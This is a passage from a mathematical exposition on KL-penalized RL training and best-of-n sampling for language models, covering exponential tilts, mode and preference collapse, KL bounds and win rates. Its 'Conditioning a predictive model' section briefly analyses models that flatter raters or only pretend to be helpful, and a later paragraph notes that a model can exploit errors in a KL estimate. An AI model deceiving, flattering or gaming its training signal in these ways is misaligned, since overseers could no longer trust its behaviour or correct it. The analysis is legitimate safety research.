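He also proves that the tilt converges to the filtered model as the penalty shrinks, but only in one direction of the KL divergence. KL(filtered || tilt) equals minus the log of the tilt's success rate, so it falls to zero. KL(tilt || filtered) is infinite at every positive penalty because the tilt gives some probability to wrong answers. Any standard language model does too, so training can't target the filtered model by minimizing KL(policy || filtered). It can instead minimize KL(filtered || policy), which is finite.

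### What training does when the penalty is small or zero

At zero penalty, all always-correct policies earn the same average reward, so the training path determines which one results. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable logit (an unnormalized log-probability) per output and gradients are exact, the gradient of average reward with respect to the logit of y is π(y)·(r(y) − R), where R is the policy's average reward. Among correct outputs, the likelier ones therefore gain faster. In Dymetman's five-output example, the correct answer with base probability 0.22 starts 2.2 times as likely as the one with 0.10, and this ratio grows throughout training, whereas the filtered model would keep it at 2.2.

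A small KL penalty restores the preference for the filtered model, but only weakly. The KL divergence from the base model is 2.30 nats for always giving the 0.10 answer and 0.69 nats for the filtered model. At β = 0.01, this gap changes the objective by 0.016, as much as a 1.6-point change in success rate would.

Dymetman argues that this weakness causes collapse in real networks. A network can easily memorize one correct output, but to reproduce the filtered model it must get the probabilities right at every branching point. His example compares two imperfect policies. The first is right 93% of the time and distributes its answers almost as the filtered model does. The second is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second scores better on the objective.

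Dymetman tests the argument on a model small enough to compute exactly. Outputs are three tokens long, from a vocabulary of three, and an output is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy's choice of last token can't depend on the first, so the policy can't represent the filtered model. At λ = 5 it puts 97% of its probability on the three outputs that repeat a single token, while the filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct outputs. At λ = 10 the policy puts 97% on one of those three. When the policy can condition on all the earlier tokens, gradient ascent from the base model still makes it collapse at large λ, though starting from a solution at moderate λ reduces this considerably.

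The convergence results are theorems, but the collapse argument is a qualitative prediction supported by one toy model, and Dymetman presents it as such. The toy model also gives a reason not to call collapse a plain failure, since the policy in this restricted family closest to the filtered model by KL(filtered || policy) is right only 39% of the time, while the collapsed policy is right nearly always.

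The zero-penalty case matters in practice because, as Lambert reports, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, includes the penalty in its standard form. Dymetman describes GRPO as the dominant method for training on checkable answers, and he cites two 2025 papers, *Understanding R1-Zero-like training* and *DAPO*, that advocate dropping the penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

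If training performs a Bayesian update on the base model, the trained model is an exact tilt of it. The exact tilt raises the success rate on every prompt where the base model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so it should be more likely than the base model to find at least one correct answer in k attempts, for any k. According to Tomihari and Sato, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on checkable answers did better than their base models for small k but could do worse for large k. Where they did worse, training must have lowered the chance of success on some problems that the base model solves occasionally, so those trained models can't be tilts of their base models toward correct answers. For example, a base model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 92%, while a policy that always gives the same wrong answer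 never will. However, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged reinforcement learning can beat the base model even at large k.

### Should a model stay random?

Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse is undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a model that keeps a full distribution can express its uncertainty. They also note that the single most likely output is often poor. In translation, for example, methods that use the whole distribution can do substantially better.

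Alignment researchers have disputed this. On one view, a model should give whichever output looks best in light of its beliefs, so a policy with zero entropy (one that always gives the same answer to the same prompt) is often the right goal. If users want ten different drafts, the reward should favor variety, because there is no reason to think closeness to web text measures variety well. On this view, the KL term is only an aid to optimization, with much the same purposes that Stiennon and colleagues gave for it.

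The opposing camp wants the trained model to be a true conditional distribution of the base model, mainly because they distrust the reward. If people can't reliably reward true answers to hard questions, staying near existing text limits how far a bad reward can push the model. Some also want a model that predicts the world, and conditioning a predictor yields another prediction.

Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. With one attempt, always answering A succeeds 60% of the time, and sampling in proportion to belief succeeds 52% of the time. With ten attempts and a reliable checker, always answering A still succeeds 60% of the time, but sampling succeeds 99.8% of the time. The zero-entropy camp can correctly reply that, in principle, a reward for the best *set* of ten attempts would also produce variety, but most training scores attempts one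 at a time.

The harder disagreement is over how much to trust the reward. When the reward is accurate and only one answer is needed, there is a good case for a policy with zero entropy. But when the reward is learned, the base model is a second source of information about what a sensible output looks like, and discarding it would be a mistake whether or not one calls it a prior.

### Conditioning a predictive model

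Hubinger and colleagues are interested in the Bayesian result because of its implications for safety. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of text in the world, and they hope to use it safely by conditioning it on benign circumstances. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that training on human feedback produces such a predictor under some condition, rather than an agent pursuing high reward. If the hypothesis is true, developers can look for a safe condition and choose the reward to match, whereas an agent would pursue its objective whatever condition they intended.

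They conclude that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the theorem of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, partly because many rewards don't correspond to a clear condition. For example, rewarding images that people find beautiful might condition the model on a more beautiful world, or on a flatterer who knows the rater's taste. Trained models also often get stuck on one rewarded behaviour, which the exact posterior would not do, and this suggests that they may differ from the posterior in other ways.

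The theorem is too weak to support this use of it. It describes only the probabilities of outputs, and two networks can give the same probabilities on the training prompts while computing them differently and behaving differently on other prompts.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The tilt preserves the base model's odds between equally rewarded outputs. So if text from both sources earns the same rewards, even the exact posterior has the same ratio of pretenders to helpful AIs as the base model, however large λ is.

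### Preference collapse

When the reward represents people who disagree, multiplying by the prior may be the wrong operation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that at λ = 1 the tilted model's odds between two outputs are the base model's odds times the labelers' odds. Suppose the base model suggests coffee over tea 80:20 and people prefer coffee 60:40. The odds are 4 and 1.5, their product is 6, and the trained model suggests coffee about 86% of the time. If the base model's split were 20:80 instead, the product would be 0.375, and the trained model would suggest coffee only about 27% of the time, although most people prefer it.

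The reward model in this example is perfect, so better data wouldn't help. When the base model's odds are extreme, the labelers' odds hardly affect the result, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that one response's share of the pair's probability under the base model was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

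Whether this is a bias depends on the question. If one answer is true, and the base model's probabilities and the labelers' votes are independent evidence about which one it is, then multiplying the odds is correct and 86% is the right degree of confidence. If the question is a matter of taste, the model should reproduce the 60:40 split instead. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit their goal to prompts without a single correct answer.

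Their measurements also mix opinion with wording. A response's probability shrinks with every token, so if each extra token has a probability of about one half, a response 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. They suggest that length may explain the extreme odds they saw. Those odds don't show that the base model strongly favours one opinion, because a model can express the same opinion in many strings.

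To fix this, they replace the penalty with a term R(π), chosen so that adding it to the reward makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r). They prove that R(π) must be −log π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's outputs, −log π is the policy's entropy, so the objective rewards variety and no longer depends on the base model. In the coffee example, the optimal policy then gives the 60:40 split.

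In Bayesian terms, this replaces the base model with a uniform prior over all strings, and nearly all strings are gibberish. If one string in 10¹⁰⁰ were readable, readable text would need scores about 230 points higher than gibberish to make up half the output. A reward model trained only on sensible text can't be relied on to score readable text that much higher. The plain version did produce unnatural text. The perplexity of a small model, OPT-1.3B, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Perplexity here is roughly the number of tokens the model was choosing among at each step.

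The working version applies the entropy term to responses whose base probability is above a threshold and the KL penalty to the rest. This amounts to a prior that is flat over likely responses and equal to the base model on unlikely ones. Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between the trained model's split on a pair of responses and the reward model's. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining mismatch is still large, since a model that always took one side of an evenly divided question would have a divergence of only 0.69.

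## The distribution that best-of-n sampling produces

Best-of-n has no training step, so we can calculate its distribution over outputs directly. Let F(y) be the reward quantile of an output y, which is the probability that a fresh base sample scores no higher than y. Let F⁻(y) be the probability that a fresh sample scores strictly lower. The n samples are independent, so all of them score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The probability that the best score equals r(y) is therefore

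F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues assume that no two outputs have the same reward, in which case the formula gives the probability that best-of-n returns y. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, also cover ties. If best-of-n picks at random among the samples tied for the highest reward, the formula gives the total probability of all outputs with the same reward as y, and these outputs have the same relative probabilities as under the base model.

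Suppose a model has a bad, a middling and a good output, with base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their quantiles are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-four returns the bad output with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.008, the middling one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648, and the good one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The middling output is thus slightly more likely than under the base model. With n = 10, its probability drops to 0.349 and the good output's rises to 0.651.

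Most language model outputs are much less likely than these, and for them the formula becomes simpler. Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = p(y) when rewards are distinct, we can factor the difference of powers:

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ = p(y) · [ F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(y)ⁿ⁻²·F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹ ].

The bracket has n terms. If p(y) is tiny, F and F⁻ are almost equal, every term is close to F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and the probability of returning y is approximately

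n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · p(y).

This form is exact when the rewards of base samples have a continuous distribution. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, a 2026 paper on post-training, derives it from the reward quantiles. With continuous rewards, the quantile of a base sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest of n such quantiles is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹.

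### An exponential tilt by the log of the quantile

We can rewrite the continuous form as

p(y) · exp( (n−1)·log F(y) ) · n.

This is an exponential tilt of the base distribution with tilt strength n − 1 and normalizer Z = 1/n. The reward in the exponent is log F(y), so the original score r(y) matters only through its quantile. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that the best-of-n distribution is therefore the exact optimum of a KL-penalized training problem with this reward and β = 1/(n−1). For discrete outputs, they make the match exact by adding a correction of at most (log n)/(n−1) to the reward.

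The logarithm makes best-of-n much better at avoiding poor outputs than at choosing among good ones. Best-of-eight multiplies the odds of one output against another by the seventh power of the ratio of their quantiles. The factor is 50⁷, or about 800 billion, for an output at the median against one at the 1st percentile. It is about 119 for the 99th percentile against the median, and only 1.07 for the 99.9th against the 99th.

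Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of rewards, because any increasing transformation of the scores leaves every quantile in this formula unchanged. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a measure of reward model error should also depend only on ranking. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not which sample best-of-n selects, so they measure how often the model and the true reward disagree about which of two base samples is better.

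Scale invariance also means that best-of-n selects equally strongly on every prompt. If all the outputs for a prompt are about equally good and their scores differ by 0.001 because of noise in the reward model, best-of-n favours the top-scoring ones as strongly as if the scores differed by 10. A tilt by the reward itself would barely change the distribution on such a prompt. For continuous rewards, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that the two distributions are identical only if the reward is a linear function of log F.

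### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return y only if y appears among the n samples. Each sample is y with probability p(y). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so

probability of returning y ≤ n · p(y).

The log of the ratio between new and base probability is therefore at most log n for every output, and so is its average, the KL divergence. The proof doesn't use the reward, so the bound holds for any rule that returns one of n independent base samples, however bad the reward model is.

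Suppose the base model produces some output once in a million samples and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-1,000 makes this output at most 1,000 times as likely, so it returns the output at most once in a thousand prompts. Returning it half the time would require an n of about 693,000. Tilting by the reward is not limited to a factor of n, and neither is a system that applies best-of-n repeatedly within one output, for example after every block of tokens.

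### KL divergence and win rate

The cap of log n is slightly loose, and for continuous rewards we can calculate the KL exactly. Write U for the quantile of the output that best-of-n returns. The ratio of new to base probability is n·Uⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = log n + (n−1) · (average of log U).

U is the largest of n uniform numbers. The negative log of a uniform number has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the smallest of n independent exponentials has mean 1/n. The average of log U is therefore −1/n, which gives

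KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law gives an intuition for this result. Best-of-n roughly restricts the base distribution to its top 1/n, and conditioning on an event with probability 1/n gives a KL divergence of exactly log n nats. The KL divergence for best-of-n is lower, by almost one nat when n is large, because best-of-n sometimes returns outputs from below the top 1/n. It is 0.193 nats for n = 2 and 3.17 nats for n = 64.

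If there are no ties, best-of-n sampling beats a single base sample with probability n/(n+1). To see why, suppose we draw n + 1 base samples and treat one as the opponent. By symmetry, the opponent is the best of them with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise the best of the other n beats it. The win rate is 67% for best-of-two, 80% for best-of-four and 98.5% for best-of-64.

With ties, n/(n+1) becomes an upper limit on the win rate, as Beirami and colleagues prove. If every sample gets a random number and the higher number wins when two scores are equal, the symmetry argument gives a win rate of exactly n/(n+1). Under this rule, the winner among the n samples has the highest random number of any that tied for best, so it beats an equally scored opponent at least half the time. Counting each tie as half a win instead therefore cannot raise its win rate.

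The probability that best-of-m scores no higher than y is F(y)ᵐ, so drawing n samples from the best-of-m distribution and keeping the best is the same as best-of-nm. Sessa and colleagues use this to train a model in small steps, with each step imitating best-of-two from a recent version of the model. Ten ideal steps give best-of-1,024. Each step has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from the version before it, but the final model's divergence from the original is 5.93 nats, about three times the sum of the steps. Small KL divergences between successive versions therefore don't guarantee a small divergence from the original model.

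#### Measuring averages under best-of-n

OpenAI describes a way to estimate the average gold reward under best-of-n that wastes fewer samples than running the procedure many times and scoring the winners. The method draws N samples once, ranks them by proxy reward, and considers every subset of size n. The sample ranked k-th from the bottom is the best in each subset that combines it with n − 1 of the k − 1 samples below it. Its weight is the number of such subsets divided by the number of all subsets of size n. The weighted average of gold reward estimates the result of best-of-n, and the same samples work for every n up to N. The top sample gets weight n/N, compared with 1/N in an unweighted average.

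As n grows, the estimate depends on fewer samples. Choi and colleagues calculate that weighting by n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ gives an effective sample size of (2n−1)/n² times the pool size. A pool of 1,000 samples is equivalent to about 750 equally weighted samples for best-of-two and 234 for best-of-eight.

### The KL formula is an upper bound

For several years researchers used log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues list six papers and posts that did so, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, and prove that the formula is only an upper bound for language models. OpenAI's post had stated that the formula is exact when no single output has positive probability. Language models violate this condition because every output they can produce has positive probability.

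In the proof, each output y occupies an interval of length p(y) on the line of quantiles from 0 to 1. The formula uses a best-of-n weight that increases across each interval. Every point in an interval represents the same output, so the actual KL depends only on the average weight over the interval, and averaging reduces the KL. The formula therefore overstates the KL by the amount that comes from variation in weight within intervals.

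The main example is the earlier toy model, in which outputs A and B are equally likely. Best-of-n returns the worse output, B, only if all n samples are B, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. However large n is, the KL can't exceed log 2, which is the KL of always returning A.

| n | KL by the formula | True KL, toy model | n/(n+1) | True win rate, toy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
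| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.668 | 88.9% | 74.8% |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 99.9% | 75.0% |

#### When the formula is accurate

The formula works well when n times the base probability of the returned output is much less than 1, so that this output is unlikely to appear more than once among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two base samples are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error for best-of-16 is at most 0.0005 nats. The bound can be loose. At the same probability, it rises to about 2 nats for n = 1,000, but in their numerical examples with equally likely outputs, the formula stays accurate as long as n is far below the number of outputs.

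Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, state the formula as an equality for continuous rewards and argue in a footnote that it is nearly exact for real models because each response has a very low probability. The approximation is reasonable for paragraphs of free text but not for short answers. If a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with the same sentence 80% of the time and that sentence has the highest reward, the KL can never exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, whereas the formula gives 2.05 nats at n = 20.

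Ties between different outputs have the same effect as repeated samples. Suppose the base model solves a maths problem 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Eight samples may all be different strings, but the reward only separates correct answers from wrong ones. Best-of-eight succeeds 57% of the time, and its KL is 0.67 nats, compared with 1.20 without ties. Choi and colleagues note that giving many outputs the same top score keeps the KL of best-of-n low even for large n.

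Published plots of reward against KL that use the formula overstate the KL of best-of-n, so its true curve is at least as good as the one they show. Later work, such as *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), gives the formula as an upper bound on this KL.

### A better estimate of the KL

In principle we could calculate the true KL from the exact probabilities, but this requires F(y) and F⁻(y) to a precision finer than p(y), which is hopeless for outputs that the base model almost never produces. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only ε, the base model's probability of the output that best-of-n returned:

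(1−ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1−(1−ε)ⁿ) · log[ (1−(1−ε)ⁿ) / ε ].

The expression treats the top interval of length ε on the quantile line as a single output and the rest as continuous. The quantity 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ is the probability that this output appears at least once among the n samples. If ε is the base probability of the highest-reward output, the expression is a proven upper bound on the KL. That output is usually unknown, so the estimator uses the base probability of the returned output instead and averages over several runs.

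In the toy model ε is always 1/2. For n = 8, the true KL is 0.668 nats, the estimate is 0.672 and the formula gives 1.204. For n = 2, the true KL is 0.131, the estimate is 0.179 and the formula gives 0.193, so the estimate improves less on the formula at small n. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value, and the two converge as ε approaches zero. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is always at least the true KL. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated examples.

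The KL estimate is noisy when a rare output has the highest reward. One of the paper's examples has five outputs, the best of which has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. The true KL levels off at about 1.4 nats once best-of-n reliably finds the best of the four common outputs, then starts to climb again as n approaches 10,000, toward a limit of 9.2 nats. When n is near 10,000, some runs find the rare output and others don't, so estimates from single runs vary widely.

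They also tried the estimator on Google's open language model Gemma 9B, using four hand-picked prompts. On the two prompts with the least varied responses, including the one about the capital of France, the formula's value was far too high even when n was about 20. The new estimate was close to a tighter upper bound they calculated from 100 samples.

The reward in this experiment was the log-probability that Gemma itself gave to the response. This choice makes the formula's failure easy to show, because the highest-reward output is also the most likely one, so repeated samples have the largest possible effect. Rewarding short responses gave similar results, but shorter responses also tend to be more likely. The formula would probably be more accurate for a reward that favoured long or unusual answers.

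### Redrawing until a score passes a threshold

A system can also draw from the base model until an output reaches a fixed score, instead of drawing a fixed number of samples. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. It samples from the base model conditioned on meeting the threshold, so the outputs that pass keep their relative probabilities and all others get probability zero. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the threshold is 1, this distribution is exactly Dymetman's filtered model.

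Every output that passes becomes 1/w times as likely, so the KL is log(1/w). For the win rate, compare the returned output with a fresh base sample. The fresh sample fails the threshold with probability 1 − w and loses. With probability w it passes, and then the two are equally good on average, so the returned output wins half of these comparisons. The win rate is therefore

(1−w) + w/2 = 1 − w/2.

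The KL is easy to estimate without knowing the pass rate. If the procedure stopped at the M-th draw, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate. It is crude for a single prompt, since it is zero whenever the first draw passes.

To reach a win rate of 80%, the threshold rule has to accept the top 40% of base samples, which gives a KL divergence of log 2.5, or 0.92 nats. Best-of-four reaches the same win rate with a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. The difference grows with the win rate and approaches 1 − log 2, about 0.31 nats, as the win rate approaches 100%. At the KL divergence of best-of-two, the threshold rule wins 59% of comparisons, while best-of-two wins 67%.

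Best-of-n does better than the threshold rule because it distinguishes between outputs on the same side of the threshold. With a 40% pass rate, the threshold rule multiplies the probability of every output above the 60th percentile by 2.5 and removes everything below it. An output that barely passes therefore gains as much as the best one, and an output that narrowly misses is removed. Best-of-four multiplies an output's probability by 4·F(y)³, which is 0.5 at the median, 0.86 at the 60th percentile, 2.9 at the 90th and 4 at the top. Since the win rate is the average quantile of the returned output, the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL is the exponential tilt with reward F(y), whose multiplier also rises smoothly. Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of that policy's win rate.

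At the same win rate as best-of-n, the threshold rule needs (n+1)/2 draws on average instead of n. For a win rate of 80%, that is 2.5 draws instead of 4. Beirami and colleagues conclude that it may suit systems where raising reward for a given amount of computation matters more than staying close to the base model. However, if the threshold is a fixed raw score, the pass rate varies by prompt. When half of the base samples pass, the rule needs two draws on average and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats. When one in a thousand passes, it needs a thousand draws on average and the divergence is 6.9 nats. If no output can pass, sampling never stops.

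## How closely best-of-n matches the exponential tilt

Best-of-n can match an exponential tilt either in average reward and KL divergence from the base model, or in the probability it gives each output. Only the tilt achieves the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, but a policy with slightly lower reward at the same divergence can still give outputs noticeably different probabilities.

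### A model with three answers

The earlier base model gives a bad, a middling and a good answer with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. We score each answer by its win rate against a base sample, counting a tie as half a win. The bad answer never wins and ties 30% of the time, so it scores 0.15. The middling answer wins 30% of the time and ties 60%, so it scores 0.6, and the good answer scores 0.95. These scores are mid-quantiles, halfway between F⁻ and F. A policy's win rate is the average mid-quantile of its outputs.

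The exponential tilt that uses the mid-quantile as its reward (the quantile tilt) therefore has the highest win rate at a given KL. It matches the KL of best-of-four at a tilt strength of 4.26.

| Policy | Bad | Middling | Good | KL from base | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Best-of-four | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 0.445 | 0.717 |
| Quantile tilt | 0.041 | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.445 | 0.724 |

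The win rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the quantile tilt returns the bad answer five times as often as best-of-four, and the good answer noticeably more often too. The KL divergence of best-of-four from the tilt is 0.033 nats. Because the two policies have the same KL from the base, this divergence equals the tilt strength times the reward gap, 4.26 × 0.0077.

Beirami and colleagues use this model as an example and observe that the two solutions can be very different while their tradeoff curves are "strikingly close". The rewards they give for it, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, don't match their definition of the mid-quantile, but their observation also holds with the correct values.

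The size of the gap also depends on which reward defines the frontier. Suppose a reward model scores the three answers 0, 1 and 10. The ranking is the same, so best-of-four returns them with the same probabilities as before, for an average reward of 4.09. The tilt by this reward at the same KL gives them probabilities 0.152, 0.380 and 0.468, for an average of 5.06. The base model averages 1.6, so best-of-four achieves only 72% of the gain in average reward possible at this KL, although it is nearly optimal for win rate.

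### Win rate

Gui and colleagues calculate the highest possible win rate for continuous rewards, where the quantile tilt is p(y)·exp(c·F(y))/Z with tilt strength c. Because F is then uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model,

Z = (e^c − 1)/c.

Differentiating log Z gives the optimal win rate,

e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c,

and the KL is c times this win rate minus log Z. Setting the KL equal to that of best-of-n gives a direct comparison.

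| n | KL from base | Best-of-n win rate | Optimal win rate | KL(best-of-n ‖ optimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 0.020 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.12% | 94.13% | 0.002 |

The win-rate gap is largest at n = 2. In this setting the distributions are close as well as the win rates.

Best-of-n comes so close to the quantile tilt because it is itself a tilt, with exponent (n−1)·log F. When F is near 1, log F is approximately F − 1, so the two methods weight the best outputs in nearly the same way. For large n, almost every output that best-of-n returns comes from this region. The methods differ on the worst outputs, where log F falls to minus infinity while F only falls to zero. Best-of-n therefore suppresses these outputs more than its win rate requires, which is why best-of-four so rarely returns the bad answer in the three-answer model.

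Gui and colleagues see a practical advantage in best-of-n because its KL can be controlled without being estimated. Estimating KL from samples is hard, and a model trained with a penalty on the estimate can exploit its errors. In their experiments with trained models, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect. They also limit their conclusion to rewards learned only from comparisons. If a reward has a meaningful scale, a large win should count differently from a narrow one, but the win rate treats them the same.

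### Average reward and the shape of the tail

When the size of the reward matters, the gap between best-of-n and the exponential tilt depends on how the base model's rewards are distributed. Best-of-16 with continuous rewards always has a KL of 1.835 nats, so we can compare it with the tilt by the reward itself at the same KL.

For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 16 samples averages 1.77, while the tilt with the same KL divergence of 1.835 averages √(2 × 1.835), or 1.92. For exponentially distributed rewards with mean 1, the best of 16 averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16 = 3.38. The tilted mean M satisfies M − 1 − log M = KL, which gives 4.29 at the same KL. The table also includes two distributions with a maximum reward.

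| Base rewards | Base average | Best-of-16 | Tilt | Best-of-16's share of the tilt's gain | KL(best-of-16 ‖ tilt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a uniform number | −1 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | 100% | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | over 99.9% | 0.002 |
| Normal | 0 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Exponential | 1 | 3.38 | 4.29 | 72% | 0.70 |

Best-of-n falls furthest short of the tilt when the rewards have a fat upper tail. In the exponential-reward case, a tenth of the tilt's outputs have a reward above 9.9, which the base model exceeds about once in 20,000 samples. Best-of-16 can make such outputs at most 16 times as likely as under the base model, so they make up less than 0.1% of its outputs.

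The two distributions coincide only for the reward shape in the first row, where the reward is linear in log F, the condition that Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive. With this shape, the distance between a sample's reward and the maximum has an exponential distribution, so rewards are most densely packed just below the maximum. The two distributions then match for every n, with λ proportional to n − 1.

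Real language models have discrete outputs, so Balasundaram and Rameshwar also study a model with d equally likely outputs and a reward of this logarithmic form. The KL between the two distributions is then about n/(8(n−2)·d²) when d is large. With n = 10 and 100 possible outputs, the KL is 0.000016 nats, so discreteness matters little in this case, and much less than the shape of the reward distribution.

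As n increases, best-of-n can achieve a larger share of the tilt's average reward gain even as its distribution moves further from the tilt's. For normal rewards, the share rises from 92% at n = 16 to 94% at n = 1,000, while the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt rises from 0.29 to 0.67 nats. The tilt's rewards keep a standard deviation of 1, but the rewards of best-of-1,000 have a standard deviation of about 0.35.

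#### No guarantee at a fixed n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling et al., 2025) shows that best-of-n does not approximate the tilt in general when n is fixed. Its example has three answers with base probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At n = 8, best-of-n returns them with probabilities 0.100, 0.563 and 0.337, for an average reward of 0.37. The tilt with the same KL, 1.02 nats, returns them with probabilities 0.296, 0.146 and 0.558, for an average reward of 0.49.

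Much of best-of-eight's KL comes from making the middle answer nearly three times as likely. That answer is barely better than the worst one, but best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the small difference doesn't matter. The tilt makes the middle answer less likely and moves the probability to the best answer. In the paper's plot, best-of-n comes close to the frontier only around n = 50, when it returns the best answer more than 90% of the time. A tilt with the same KL returns the best answer about as often.

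*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which reviews methods for sampling approximately from the tilt, gives the same warning about best-of-n at finite n. The positive results therefore need assumptions about the reward or about how n grows with output length.

### Long outputs and very large n

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilt agree in the limit of long outputs if the model is memoryless and the reward is additive, which are both strong assumptions. A memoryless model draws each of the m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and an additive reward is the sum of a score for each token. In this limit, the number of samples grows exponentially with length, n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token.

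The proof has three steps.

1. With an additive reward, exp(λ·r) is a product of one factor per token. The tilt is therefore also memoryless, and it tilts each token's distribution separately at a cost of δ nats per token.
2. The probability that a base sample contains the tokens in proportions f is roughly exp(−m·KL(f || p)), where p is the distribution of a single token. Among exp(mδ) samples we therefore expect to find proportions with a KL of up to δ and almost none beyond it. Best-of-n keeps the highest scorer, so its token proportions approach those with the highest reward at a KL of at most δ. Those are the proportions that the tilt produces, and the two methods earn the same reward per token in the limit.
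3. The KL of best-of-n from the base is at most log n = mδ, which is the tilt's budget. The lemma described earlier then says that the KL of best-of-n from the tilt is at most λ times the difference in total reward. Since that difference becomes negligible relative to m, so does the KL.

The conclusion is that KL(best-of-n || tilt)/m goes to zero.

The match isn't exact, because best-of-n doesn't keep the tokens independent. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token outputs and n = 2, in which the highest-scoring token has base probability 0.2. Best-of-two puts this token in each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, both would hold it 11.2% of the time, but the actual figure is 7.8%. One good token is often enough for an output to win, so winning outputs with a good first token are less likely than other winners to have a good second one.

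#### What "KL divided by length" allows

A total KL that grows more slowly than m also satisfies the theorem. We can see how fast it grows by supposing that the total reward follows a normal distribution under the base model. The average of the best of n normal samples has a standard approximation for large n, and putting it into the shortfall identity gives

KL(best-of-n || tilt) ≈ ½·log(log n) − 0.31.

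Here log n is mδ, so the total KL grows without limit, but only as half the logarithm of the length m. At δ = 0.1 nats per token, it is about 2.0 nats for outputs of 1,000 tokens and 3.1 nats for 10,000 tokens, or 0.002 and 0.0003 nats per token. Two nats is a substantial difference between distributions over whole outputs. A policy that sampled from the tilt but kept only outputs in a region holding 13.5% of the tilt's probability would also be 2 nats away from the tilt.

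This happens because best-of-n's rewards fall in the narrow band described above. When rewards are normally distributed, the two methods have nearly the same average reward, but the tilt's rewards vary much more between draws.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that the two methods also agree on how quickly the probability of unusual rewards shrinks with length m. The conjecture fails for unusually low rewards. Best-of-n returns a reward below a given level only if all exp(mδ) samples fall below it. If a single sample exceeds that level with probability exp(−ma), where a is less than δ, the probability that none do is about exp(−exp(m(δ−a))). Under the tilt, the probability of a low reward shrinks only exponentially in m.

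#### The size of n

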